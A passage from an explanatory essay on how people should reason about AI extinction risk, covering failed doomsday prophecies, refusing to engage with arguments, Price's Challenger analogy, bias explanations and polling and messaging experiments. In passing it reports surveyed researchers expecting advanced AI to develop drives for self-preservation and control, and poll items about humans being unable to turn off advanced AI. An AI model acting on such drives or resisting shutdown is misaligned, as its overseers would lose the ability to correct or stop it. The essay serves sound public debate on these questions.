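Alexander then applies the criticism to his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who is worried about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. He now admits it has the same form as the coffee argument: experts were wrong about one thing, so they may be wrong about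 another. People have also correctly declared things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

Alexander is right about single examples, but his reply to the broader argument is weaker. He says that warnings of mass death have sometimes come true. That is a good answer to someone who cites overpopulation, but it doesn't change the record of predictions that everyone will die. A sceptic who drops the coffee example and relies only on those predictions still has a reason to start with a low estimate.

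### The missing observers

Some worried people object that every recorded prediction of extinction was bound to be wrong, because nobody would have survived a correct one. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes this argument in response to Briggs. It draws on Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who use the term "anthropic shadow" for the way our survival hides past risks from us. On this view, humanity could have been very lucky and be unable to tell.

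One reader, Toby, challenged the reasoning with an example in which someone tosses a biased coin hundreds of times, and a blue tile may be painted red if the coin ever lands heads. People who end up with a blue tile will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. Still, each of them should estimate the bias by counting heads, because a blue tile is also more likely when the coin rarely lands heads. Toby asked why being alive should be any different from seeing a blue tile. The essay's author replied that people can see a red tile but can't observe being dead, and the two didn't settle the matter.

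Toby's side seems stronger in an extreme case. Someone who believes that five of a revolver's six chambers are loaded, and then survives ten rounds of Russian roulette, should strongly suspect that the gun is empty. If five chambers were loaded, the chance of surviving would be about 1 in 60 million. Survival is evidence about the gun even though the player could not have observed any other result.

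Even if the objection succeeds, it only removes a reason for reassurance, without giving a reason for alarm. It also applies much less to disasters that leave survivors. If events that could wipe out humanity were common, we might expect history to contain many that killed most people but not all, but there seem to have been few or none.

When someone is certain that the world will end on a particular day and it doesn't, listeners have good reason to distrust any new date he calculates by the same method. His failure is much weaker evidence against people who never used that method.

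### Crying wolf about particular models

Sceptics also accuse AI safety advocates of having raised false alarms themselves. The journalist Kevin Roose has described a "crying wolf problem", in which people discount warnings because companies keep releasing AI systems that don't end the world. This complaint concerns particular people's records, so the appropriate standard is calibration. A record of false alarms is evidence that a forecaster is unreliable, but not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

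A critic who makes this charge needs to cite a prediction that a particular model would probably cause a catastrophe, or that one would happen by a date now past. Many of the usual examples don't qualify. OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development gave no date for a disaster. One safety advocate asked Twitter users for failed predictions of this kind and received no clear example, although fewer than 10,000 people saw the request.

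Advocates have made related mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. The rules applied from 10<sup>23</sup> calculations in training, a level that Meta had already passed with a model anyone could download. If advocates repeatedly set such limits too low, people have some reason to doubt their judgement about the next one, although proposing a rule isn't the same as predicting a disaster.

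It is hard to discredit small probabilities by pointing to catastrophes that didn't happen. Someone who gave each of ten new models a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would have thought it about 90% likely that all ten would prove safe. Yudkowsky mostly avoids making failed predictions by refusing to say when dangerous AI will arrive. Critics therefore can't fault him for getting the date wrong, though he also gets no credit for a well-timed forecast.

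### When to look more closely

Someone who knows only that a stranger is predicting the end of the world can reasonably start from the failure of earlier predictions and put the chance that this one is true at 1% or less. That record is no longer enough once they learn something about the claim that would be much more common among true claims than among false ones.

Expert opinion is one way to distinguish AI risk from some failed doomsday predictions. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes particles together, because he feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Leading physicists examined the claim and agreed that there was no danger. With AI, over half of the respondents to the large 2024 survey of researchers put the risk at 10% or more. If 60% of true doomsday claims and 5% of false ones had that much support from people in the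 field, this support would have a Bayes factor of 12 and would raise an estimate of 1% to about 11%.

Those two percentages are invented, and a sceptic could argue for others. AI researchers know how to build the technology but may be no better than anyone else at predicting what society will do with it, and many may have picked up their worry from one another. A Bayes factor of 2 would raise the estimate to only 2%. But a sceptic who makes this argument is now discussing the evidence about AI rather than relying on other people's failed prophecies.

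How people respond to criticism is also informative. According to MIT News, Clarke has said that people with genuine warnings typically give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. He also describes "first occurrence syndrome", the habit of ignoring a problem because it has never happened before. Human extinction from any cause would be a first occurrence, so the fact that it has never happened can't by itself distinguish a real threat from an imaginary one. People who want others to take AI risk seriously despite past failed predictions should be able to say which steps of their argument they can test before any disaster, and should lower their estimate of the risk if those tests go against them.

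## Declining to engage with arguments about AI risk

Some people won't listen to arguments about AI risk. Others listen, can't find a mistake, and keep the opinion they had. People worried about AI risk tend to call both groups irrational. This is a complaint about how they handled the arguments, so whether it is fair depends on whether they had a duty to listen, or to change their minds afterwards.

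### When being persuaded is not evidence

Alexander, now one of the best-known people warning about AI, once defended refusing to listen to arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history. Velikovsky seemed obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right, and so did the replies to the rebuttals, for several more rounds. Alexander stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks. Each had apparently overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another, so he must have been finding false theories convincing. He decided to believe the archaeology professors. If someone now shows him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he agrees that it makes sense but doesn't change his mind.

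Being persuaded is evidence for a claim only if arguments for true claims persuade you more often than arguments for false ones. If both persuade you 70% of the time, being persuaded has a Bayes factor of 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1, and your credence should stay where it was. The table shows what happens to a starting credence of 1% for this listener and for two who are better at telling true claims from false ones:

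| True claims persuade | False claims persuade | Bayes factor if persuaded | 1% becomes | Bayes factor if not persuaded | 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 7.5% | 0.22 | 0.2% |

The listener in the middle row learns only a little when an argument convinces her, because most arguments do. She learns more when one fails to convince her. Five persuasive arguments would raise her credence from 1% to about 4% if they were independent, but five essays by people who have read each other's work are closer to a single argument.

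A Bayes factor of 1 leaves a person's credence unchanged, and that credence needn't be zero. Alexander goes too far when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the new theory is right. Someone who starts at 1% and can't judge arguments about AI should stay at 1%, whether the persuasive arguments they hear are warnings or reassurances. Alexander limits his own use of the rule to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people should use it far more widely, but he is glad that a few never learn it, because those few discover when a basic belief is wrong.

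Other philosophers share his doubts about amateur investigation. Levy (2022) argues in *Do your own research!* that lay research on expert topics tends to undermine knowledge, though it can increase understanding, and that accepting what experts say is a far more reliable way to reach the truth. *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* describes Levy's earlier argument that someone who knows little about a subject will probably be worse off for reading a mistaken article about it. The reader won't spot every error, and even the false claims she rejects may make her other beliefs less accurate.

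Deferring to experts worked well for Alexander because the archaeologists agreed, but there is no such agreement about AI. According to Field, roughly 40% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance, while most of the XPT's superforecasters thought extinction from AI much less likely than that. A person who defers to these groups ends up unsure and has no grounds for calling the risk zero.

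AI may strengthen the case for refusing to listen to arguments. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful, which would weaken the support that arguments give to beliefs. If AI-written arguments persuaded the listener in the middle row of false claims 80% of the time instead of 60%, her Bayes factor would fall to 1.

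### Arguments that nobody in the room can fault

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* that people can be right to be closed-minded towards arguments about controversial questions in politics, religion and science. He calls someone closed-minded towards an argument if they would refuse to lower their confidence in their own view even after spending significant time on the argument, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. Nearly everyone is right to be closed-minded towards some arguments, such as a trick proof that 1 = 0.

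He argues that you can sometimes know a conclusion is false, and therefore that the argument for it is misleading, without knowing where the argument goes wrong. He also argues that if you know an argument is misleading, you shouldn't let it lower your confidence. Failing to find a flaw often isn't enough to destroy your knowledge, because you might well have failed even if the argument were bad. For example, someone who has never studied statistics learns little from failing to find a flaw in a statistical argument for telepathy, though a statistician would learn more.

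Oddly, this means ignorance can protect a belief. The amateur can reply that an expert would spot the mistake, but that reply is much weaker once she learns that many experts have examined the argument and accept it. Many AI researchers have examined and accepted arguments for taking AI risk seriously.

Fantl's defence also covers only people who know that the conclusion is false. Someone who gives doom a 1% chance thinks it might happen, so they can't claim to know that every argument for it is misleading. They may still know that particular arguments are misleading, such as a clever proof that their spam filter is about to kill everyone. Similarly, someone who thinks doom is practically certain can use Fantl's defence to ignore sceptics only if they know that doom is coming, which requires more than feeling sure.

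Lack of time is a simpler excuse. The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours, and giving that much time to each of ten alarming claims would take 20 working weeks.

### Big bang, low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He is replying to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of present risks. Price calls such dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

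His main comparison is with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused rubber seals in the booster rockets to fail. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned managers about them months earlier. The day before the launch, the engineers argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but after a NASA official said he was "appalled", they overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

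Price acknowledges that AI is different. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, the launch was the next morning, and NASA had procedures for hearing warnings, even though they failed. The comparison is also weaker because NASA could have waited for a warmer day, whereas delaying AI could mean giving up far more, and because AI's engineers disagree about the danger. The *Challenger* warning came true, and a critic could answer with one that didn't. The case illustrates well why managers should listen to engineers, but it doesn't show what managers should conclude about AI.

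Price's principle also seems to prove too much. A 1 in 100 risk to seven people amounts to 0.07 expected deaths. With eight billion lives at stake, a risk of about 1 in 114 billion gives the same expected deaths. Acting on probabilities that small would let anyone manipulate people by inventing a large enough disaster, a problem known as Pascal's mugging.

Price answers first that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and second that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The second answer should satisfy anyone who puts the risk near 1%, but not Thorstad, who put it at 1 in 5 million. A mugger can also lie about the probability as easily as about the disaster. Price therefore needs the first answer too. A claimed probability deserves attention when it comes from people with relevant knowledge who have studied the question. Many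 of the people who warn about AI meet that standard, unlike a stranger in the street.

### Who should do the checking

Price and Alexander can both be right, because a claim can deserve investigation even if not every listener has to investigate it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 3% chance of an AI disaster that would cost £100 billion. A safeguard costing £5 billion would prevent it, so she should support the safeguard only if the chance is above 5%. If she judges arguments like the listener in the middle row of the table, a persuasive argument raises her estimate to just under 4%. She will oppose the safeguard whether or not she finds the argument persuasive, so hearing it can't improve her decision.

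Now suppose she asks an adviser who judges arguments like the listener in the bottom row. The adviser has a 12.1% chance of being persuaded (0.03 × 80% + 0.97 × 10%). If the adviser is persuaded, the legislator's estimate rises to about 20% and she supports the safeguard. Otherwise, her estimate falls to 0.7%. On average, the advice prevents 0.03 × 0.8 × £100 billion = £2.4 billion of damage and leads to £0.6 billion of spending on the safeguard, so it is worth about £1.8 billion before the adviser's fee. Larger stakes make good advice more valuable, but consulting someone whose answer couldn't change the decision is still not useful.

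The adviser's accuracy is an assumption, and nobody has measured how well real advisers tell sound arguments about AI doom from unsound ones. Price thinks respected journals and national academies should help improve the debate because, when he wrote, no institution was responsible for assessing the risk. As such institutions develop, everyone else has less reason to investigate it themselves.

### When ignorance is blameworthy

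Philosophers also debate when ignorance excuses people who do something wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses what he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him unless it was his own fault, perhaps because he threw away the booklet explaining the controls. But if he didn't realise throwing it away was wrong, perhaps he wasn't to blame for that either, and anyone who blames him has to look for an earlier mistake.

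Gideon Rosen concludes that people are to blame only if, at some point, they knowingly acted against their better judgement. He adds that observers can never be confident that this happened. On this view, hardly anyone could fairly be blamed for ignoring AI risk, since most people who ignore it think they are being sensible.

FitzPatrick (2008) sets a lower bar for blame in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*. He holds that ignorance is culpable if someone could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, given their abilities and opportunities, but failed to through a vice such as arrogance, laziness or contempt. His example is Potter, a ruthless businessman who dismisses moral criticism as "socialist". Potter would never rely on a single group of self-interested analysts to predict interest rates, so he knows how to check claims carefully but doesn't do the same for his moral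 views. An AI researcher is in a similar position if they demand careful experiments before believing a colleague's test score but reject the case for AI risk after reading a headline.

FitzPatrick also accepts that some facts are so hard to establish that careful people can disagree about them without blame. The probability of doom is surely one such fact. A critic therefore has to show how someone avoided the evidence, and can't infer fault from a low or high estimate. Even then, FitzPatrick admits that nobody has a clear rule for separating hard cases from blameworthy ones.

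Philosophers disagree about whether neglecting evidence is irrational, or only immoral or imprudent. Flores and Woodard argue that standards of good reasoning cover how people gather evidence. On the opposing view, those standards cover only how well beliefs fit the evidence people already have. Under that view, someone who has read nothing about AI could be rational in putting the chance of doom at 1%, but still be wrong to advise a government based on that estimate.

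It is also unclear how much checking is enough. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) calls a duty to question all one's beliefs poor advice, and a duty to reflect to a "reasonable degree" too vague to help. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, argues that the duty to know must have limits because nobody can foresee every consequence of their actions.

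People's roles help to set those limits. Sanford Goldberg argues in *Should have known* that a person's role can entitle others to expect them to know certain things, although someone who falls short isn't always to blame. For example, patients can expect a doctor to keep up with medical research, such as the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, objects that a society can have bad expectations, such as expecting people to disbelieve victims of sexual assault. Likewise, a laboratory can't excuse its executives for ignoring critics on the grounds that nobody there expects them to listen.

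### What to expect of different people

To judge whether someone should engage with the arguments, ask about their role, what depends on their decision, how much inquiry would cost them, and whether they could rely on someone else's judgement. The answers differ greatly between four kinds of people:

| | What depends on their view | Cost of inquiry | Whom they can rely on | What others can fairly expect |
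|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | One vote among millions | High compared with their influence | Experts, who disagree | Not to claim they have refuted arguments they haven't read |
| Legislator | Laws that bind everyone | Moderate, since staff can help | Advisers with different views | To get competent advice before voting |
| Machine-learning researcher | Usually little, but much more if they advise others | Low for technical questions | Colleagues who study the risk | To read the main arguments before publicly rejecting them |
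| Laboratory executive | What the company builds and releases | Low compared with the company's resources | Independent critics, for advice only | To seek out strong objections and let them affect decisions |

Suppose a citizen could judge the arguments as well as the legislator's adviser, and had a one in ten million chance of deciding whether the country adopted the safeguard. Her inquiry would be worth £1.8 billion ÷ 10 million = £180 to the country. That might justify an afternoon's reading, but spread over 80 hours it comes to £2.25 an hour. If she judges arguments no better than the listener in the middle row, the reading is worth nothing for this purpose.

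A legislator with a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote has far more reason to inquire, since the same advice is worth £18 million in her case. She doesn't have to master the subject years in advance. Rosen, as quoted in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), describes a duty to take steps so that "when the time comes to act", a person knows what they ought to. A legislator with no AI bill to consider can reasonably read about hospitals instead, but one who is about to vote on AI safeguards can't excuse herself by saying the subject is too technical, because she can ask for help.

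Machine-learning researchers are harder to judge. In Field's survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values. If everyone answered both questions, at least 10% of respondents agreed while knowing little about one of the main reasons for concern.

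People can understand an idea without knowing the technical term for it. Half of Field's respondents expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence". A researcher who improves medical scans and never comments on AI risk may have no more duty to study it than an interested citizen does. Her duty grows if she tells a journalist that the danger is imaginary, because readers will assume that she has studied it. She may also need to reconsider the subject if her reason for ignoring it no longer holds. For example, 42% of Field's respondents agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, but that would be a poor reason to keep ignoring AI risk if AI advanced much faster than expected.

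Executives have the weakest excuse for refusing to engage, because they can pay people to investigate and their decisions may endanger others. They also need critics whose jobs don't depend on agreeing with them. Thiokol's engineers had the relevant knowledge and their managers heard them out, but the engineers had no power to stop the Challenger launch. An executive who meets with critics after setting the release date may be repeating that mistake.

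### Silence, firmness and mockery

Someone can decline a debate and still engage with the arguments. Pinker declined to debate Alexander, but he has been responding to warnings about AI in print for years. A critic can complain that those responses are poor, but not that they don't exist. Someone who stays out of the subject altogether is even harder to fault, unless their role requires them to know about it.

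People who hear the arguments and don't change their minds may be stubborn, may find the arguments weak, or may have known them already, in which case hearing them again should change nothing. It is fair to ask them which step they reject. "I can't say, but I don't trust my judgement here" is a respectable answer from a citizen, but an executive who gives it should bring in someone whose judgement he does trust. Fantl thinks that people who have privately ruled out changing their minds should often decline to argue, because pretending to be open-minded is deceptive and admitting to being closed-minded often makes the conversation useless.

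Mockery needs more justification than silence because it implies that the arguments don't deserve listeners' attention. Someone who says "I can't judge these arguments" can't consistently add that only a fool would believe them. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors couldn't have had the expertise to reject the concerns with the certainty that such high stakes require. They were entitled to argue that present harms deserve more attention, which is a claim about priorities. But their editorial also compared talk of doomsday to a magician's trick that distracts people from the real issues, and suggested that such talk helps technology companies. Even if it does, that doesn't show that the warnings are false.

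### Worried people who won't read sceptics

Some people worried about AI risk refuse to read sceptics because the sceptics "haven't engaged with the arguments" or work for companies that profit from AI. The first complaint is sometimes true, but checking whether it is true of a particular sceptic requires reading them or relying on someone who has. The second repeats *Nature*'s mistake of judging a claim by who benefits from it.

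A nurse who worries about AI because she trusts the researchers who warn about it has no duty to read every rebuttal. A safety researcher who advises governments should know the best objections, including Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using extinction probabilities in policy. An executive who thinks there is a 20% chance of doom also needs to hear from sceptics, some of whom may think his company's safeguards solve the wrong problem.

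Alexander's story about Velikovsky is a warning especially for people who became alarmed after reading a few brilliant essays. If they knew little about AI at the time, their conviction may be weak evidence that the essays were right. They can test themselves by reading an equally able sceptic. If the sceptic convinces them just as completely, and a reply then wins them back, they are easy to persuade on this subject and should put less trust in whichever essay they read last.

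Price's principle that a possible catastrophe deserves investigation doesn't exempt worried people from this test, because a fair investigation includes reasons for thinking the danger is small. The principle also applies to the measures that worried people propose. If a sceptic with relevant expertise warns that enforcing a global ban on advanced AI would require a dangerous amount of surveillance, the ban's supporters should investigate that warning before dismissing it.

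## Explaining public fear or calm by laboratory biases

People can avoid answering an argument about AI risk by explaining why someone would fall for it. Price cites a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics said warnings of AI doom "sound closer to a religion than research". From the other side, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) attributes the public's calm partly to a reluctance to think about death and a poor grasp of exponential growth.

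People often explain public fear or calm about AI with biases from laboratory psychology. To explain fear, they cite dread, availability (judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind) and the conjunction fallacy (finding a detailed story more likely than a simpler one it contains). To explain calm, they cite optimism, scope neglect (reacting similarly to large and small harms) and normalcy bias (expecting life to go on as usual). These are criticisms of how people reason, but most of the experiments behind them had nothing to do with AI.

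### What the classic experiments measured

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), the draft of a chapter published in 2008, describes many of these experiments. In a 1978 study of availability, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various things cause death. People thought accidents kill as many people as disease, but disease kills about 16 times as many. They also wrongly thought homicide kills more people than diabetes does. Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths that two newspapers reported. People's errors closely followed the papers' selective coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match.

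Tversky and Kahneman tested for the conjunction fallacy by describing a woman called Linda to 88 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. The students ranked eight statements about her by probability, and 89% put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

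Some students might have misunderstood the question, so another experiment used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. Of 125 students, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra green at the start, so it can never win unless the shorter one wins too.

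In the best-known experiment on scope neglect, Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

In the first two cases, researchers could identify the mistakes from death records and the laws of probability, whatever their own opinions. In the birds experiment, the first group offered 4 cents a bird and the third about 0.04 cents. If each bird is worth roughly the same, at least one of these answers is wrong, but the first could be too high or the last too low. Scope neglect therefore can't show by itself that people care too little about extinction.

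### What a bias explanation needs

To attribute someone's concern about AI to a bias, a critic needs a benchmark for the right level of concern, a prediction that could fail, and evidence that the bias affects answers about AI and outweighs biases in the other direction.

The benchmark is the hardest to supply, since nobody has the equivalent of death records for extinction by AI. "Overreaction" means reacting more than the danger warrants, so anyone who reports it as a psychological finding has already assumed how large the danger is. Suppose a woman gives AI doom a 2% chance. A psychologist who thinks the right figure is 0.01% may blame films for raising her estimate, while one who thinks it is 20% may blame normalcy bias for lowering it. Both psychologists can find a plausible cause without learning anything about AI.

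An experiment by Latané and Darley shows why the benchmark matters. They let smoke into a room, and 75% of people who were alone there left to report it. If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would do so about 98% of the time. But when three unsuspecting people sat together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. People who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

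Yudkowsky offers the smoke-filled room experiment as one possible answer to people who ask why, if an existential risk is real, more people aren't acting on it. This is a fair use of the experiment, because the question assumes that the risk is real. But people would also sit calmly in a room with no smoke, so we can't tell from their calm whether there is smoke.

Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation has trouble meeting the second requirement. They argue that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people because people push away reminders of death. Yet they also report intense public interest in a child's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and they credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion. They attribute the interest in the suicide to how easily parents can imagine losing a child, and the film's effect to memories of the Second World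 War. They may be right, but a theory that can explain both the failure and the success of messages about death needs to predict in advance which will happen.

They also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. This is useful for campaigners, but it doesn't show that fear of death was the reason. They cite surveys in which the public considers an AI catastrophe unlikely, and that belief could explain the result without any bias.

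### One bias, two conclusions

Alexander (2019), in *Caution On Bias Arguments*, points out that people can name biases on both sides of any issue. Someone might support moon colonies because of science fiction, or oppose them because of an innate preference for forests and grassland. Alexander says critics could accuse him of a conservative bias because he is a well-off white man, or of a liberal bias because he is an atheist psychiatrist in San Francisco. People also notice bias against their own side more readily than bias in its favour. When experimenters showed partisans a video meant as a neutral account of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, each side thought it favoured the other.

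With AI, a single bias can often explain either fear or calm, as two more findings from Yudkowsky's chapter show. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging risks and benefits by a general feeling of liking or dislike. In one experiment, people given information that made a technology seem riskier also rated its benefits lower, though none of the information was about benefits. The planning fallacy is the habit of expecting projects to finish sooner than they do. Students took an average of 55 days to complete a thesis, 22 more than they had predicted and 7 more than their worst-case estimate.

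| Bias | How it could produce fear of AI | How it could produce calm |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Films make an AI takeover easy to picture | Nobody can remember a human extinction |
| Conjunction fallacy | A detailed story of disaster seems likely | A detailed story of how safeguards will work seems likely |
| Scope neglect | A small AI accident causes almost as much alarm as a large one | Extinction causes little more alarm than a large accident |
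| Affect heuristic | People who dislike AI companies overrate the danger | People who enjoy using chatbots underrate it |
| Planning fallacy | People expect powerful AI too soon | People expect adequate safeguards too soon |

People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Seven independent events with a 90% chance each will all happen only 48% of the time, while at least one of seven independent events with a 10% chance each will happen 52% of the time. This bias makes people overestimate the chance of doom if many things have to go wrong, and underestimate it if any one of many failures would be enough, as Yudkowsky thinks. The sceptics and worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed about which is the case, so a critic has to settle that part of the argument about AI before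 knowing whether the bias raises or lowers people's estimates.

Even then, the critic would need to know how strong each bias is. Suppose films tripled a person's estimate and the lack of any precedent divided it by ten. The estimate would then be less than a third of what it should be, even though the critic was right that films had raised it. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured either effect on p(doom).

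### What concern in a poll means

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A sceptic might call this a panic, and a worried person a sensible response to the danger.

Neither poll asked for a probability. Parents can be very concerned about an illness that they think has a one in ten thousand chance of harming their child, because concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone is preventing it. Someone who puts AI doom at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. People who say AI is developing too fast may be thinking about jobs or electricity bills. Asking for a probability doesn't fully solve the problem, because the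 public's answers in the XPT experiment depended enormously on the format.

Other questions make the public look calm. In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. A person can be concerned about all of these problems, including AI, and still rank AI last.

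Surveys of specialists need the same care. Karanam, a researcher at University College London, read thousands of AI researchers' answers about their concerns. Existential risk wasn't among the ten most common, and only 3% worried about it most. Karanam calls this a corrective to media hype, but the answers don't conflict with the high estimates of extinction risk in the 2024 survey of researchers. A researcher whose main worry is misinformation could still give extinction a 10% chance.

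### Experiments with messages about AI

Researchers have begun to test directly what changes people's views of AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

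The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. These shifts are about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increase in the third experiment was 0.31, which was not reliable after correcting for the number of tests.

The experiments also tested a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites these results as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction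 simply distracts individuals, but notes that it could still affect funding or regulators' priorities.

Someone who changes their mind after reading a headline may have learned something new from it, so the change alone doesn't show bias. A better test keeps the information the same and changes something that shouldn't matter. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by varying the use of human-like wording. Critics have long argued that saying AI "thinks" or "decides" misleads people about what it can do and feeds their fears.

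In their main comparison, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. One version of the language-model text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured wording having no effect on 12 of 13 measures. One of the 12 was fear of losing control to AI, where the results were about seven times as probable if wording had no effect as if it had one. This bias explanation made a testable prediction that failed in the short run, though a single session can't rule out a gradual effect over years.

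Another 97 people read warnings about AI, including excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks and a news story about Hinton leaving Google. Their confidence in safety testing fell, as did their average rating of AI's effect on society, from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale. The average rating rose slightly in the other four groups.

The same people's agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell from 3.21 to 3.07, but the statements used after the reading were different, and some were more extreme, such as the claim that humans might be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell further, by 0.29 and 0.41 points, in the two groups that read neutral texts about language models. The warnings may therefore have increased fear of losing control, though Hou and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive. Overall, people responded more to the texts' content than to human-like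 wording, as reasonable readers should, although this doesn't show that the warnings were correct.

Field's reading experiment found no reliable effect on AI experts, but only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. Field could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

### Selection, news and trust

Opinions can also differ because people hear different things. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the questions both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates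 the change because people chose from seven broad ranges, and 61% of them chose the same one both times.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers.

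Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate was already 34 percentage points above the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, and the talk added about six more. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the Harvard question asked people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, and part from AI's progress since 2023. But people who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are probably already more worried than average. This selection can make a group's average very high without anyone reasoning badly.

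Selection also affects which arguments people encounter. One member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, who puts the chance of doom by 2070 at around 10%, worries that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments for the danger, while no community has put similar effort into arguments against it. People who find the case silly usually work on something else, so they never develop their objections. Other members compared this with Christian apologetics, since Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics. A fair-minded newcomer may find an answer to every common objection and conclude that the defenders are right.

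Suppose there are 20 equally strong, independent arguments on each side, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5 in its own direction, so that together they cancel out. If worried people have found 15 of theirs and sceptics only 3, a reader who weighs all 18 correctly will multiply the odds of doom by 1.5<sup>12</sup>, or about 130. Someone who started at 1% would end at 57%. The reader may be making a mistake by forgetting how much harder one side has searched.

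This doesn't show that the worried side is wrong. As one of the Samotsvety forecasters pointed out, defenders of evolution also built up many replies to creationists, and they were right. Selection can also favour calm. An engineer at a company that sells AI may hear many reasons to continue and few to stop, because colleagues who found the reasons to stop convincing may have left.

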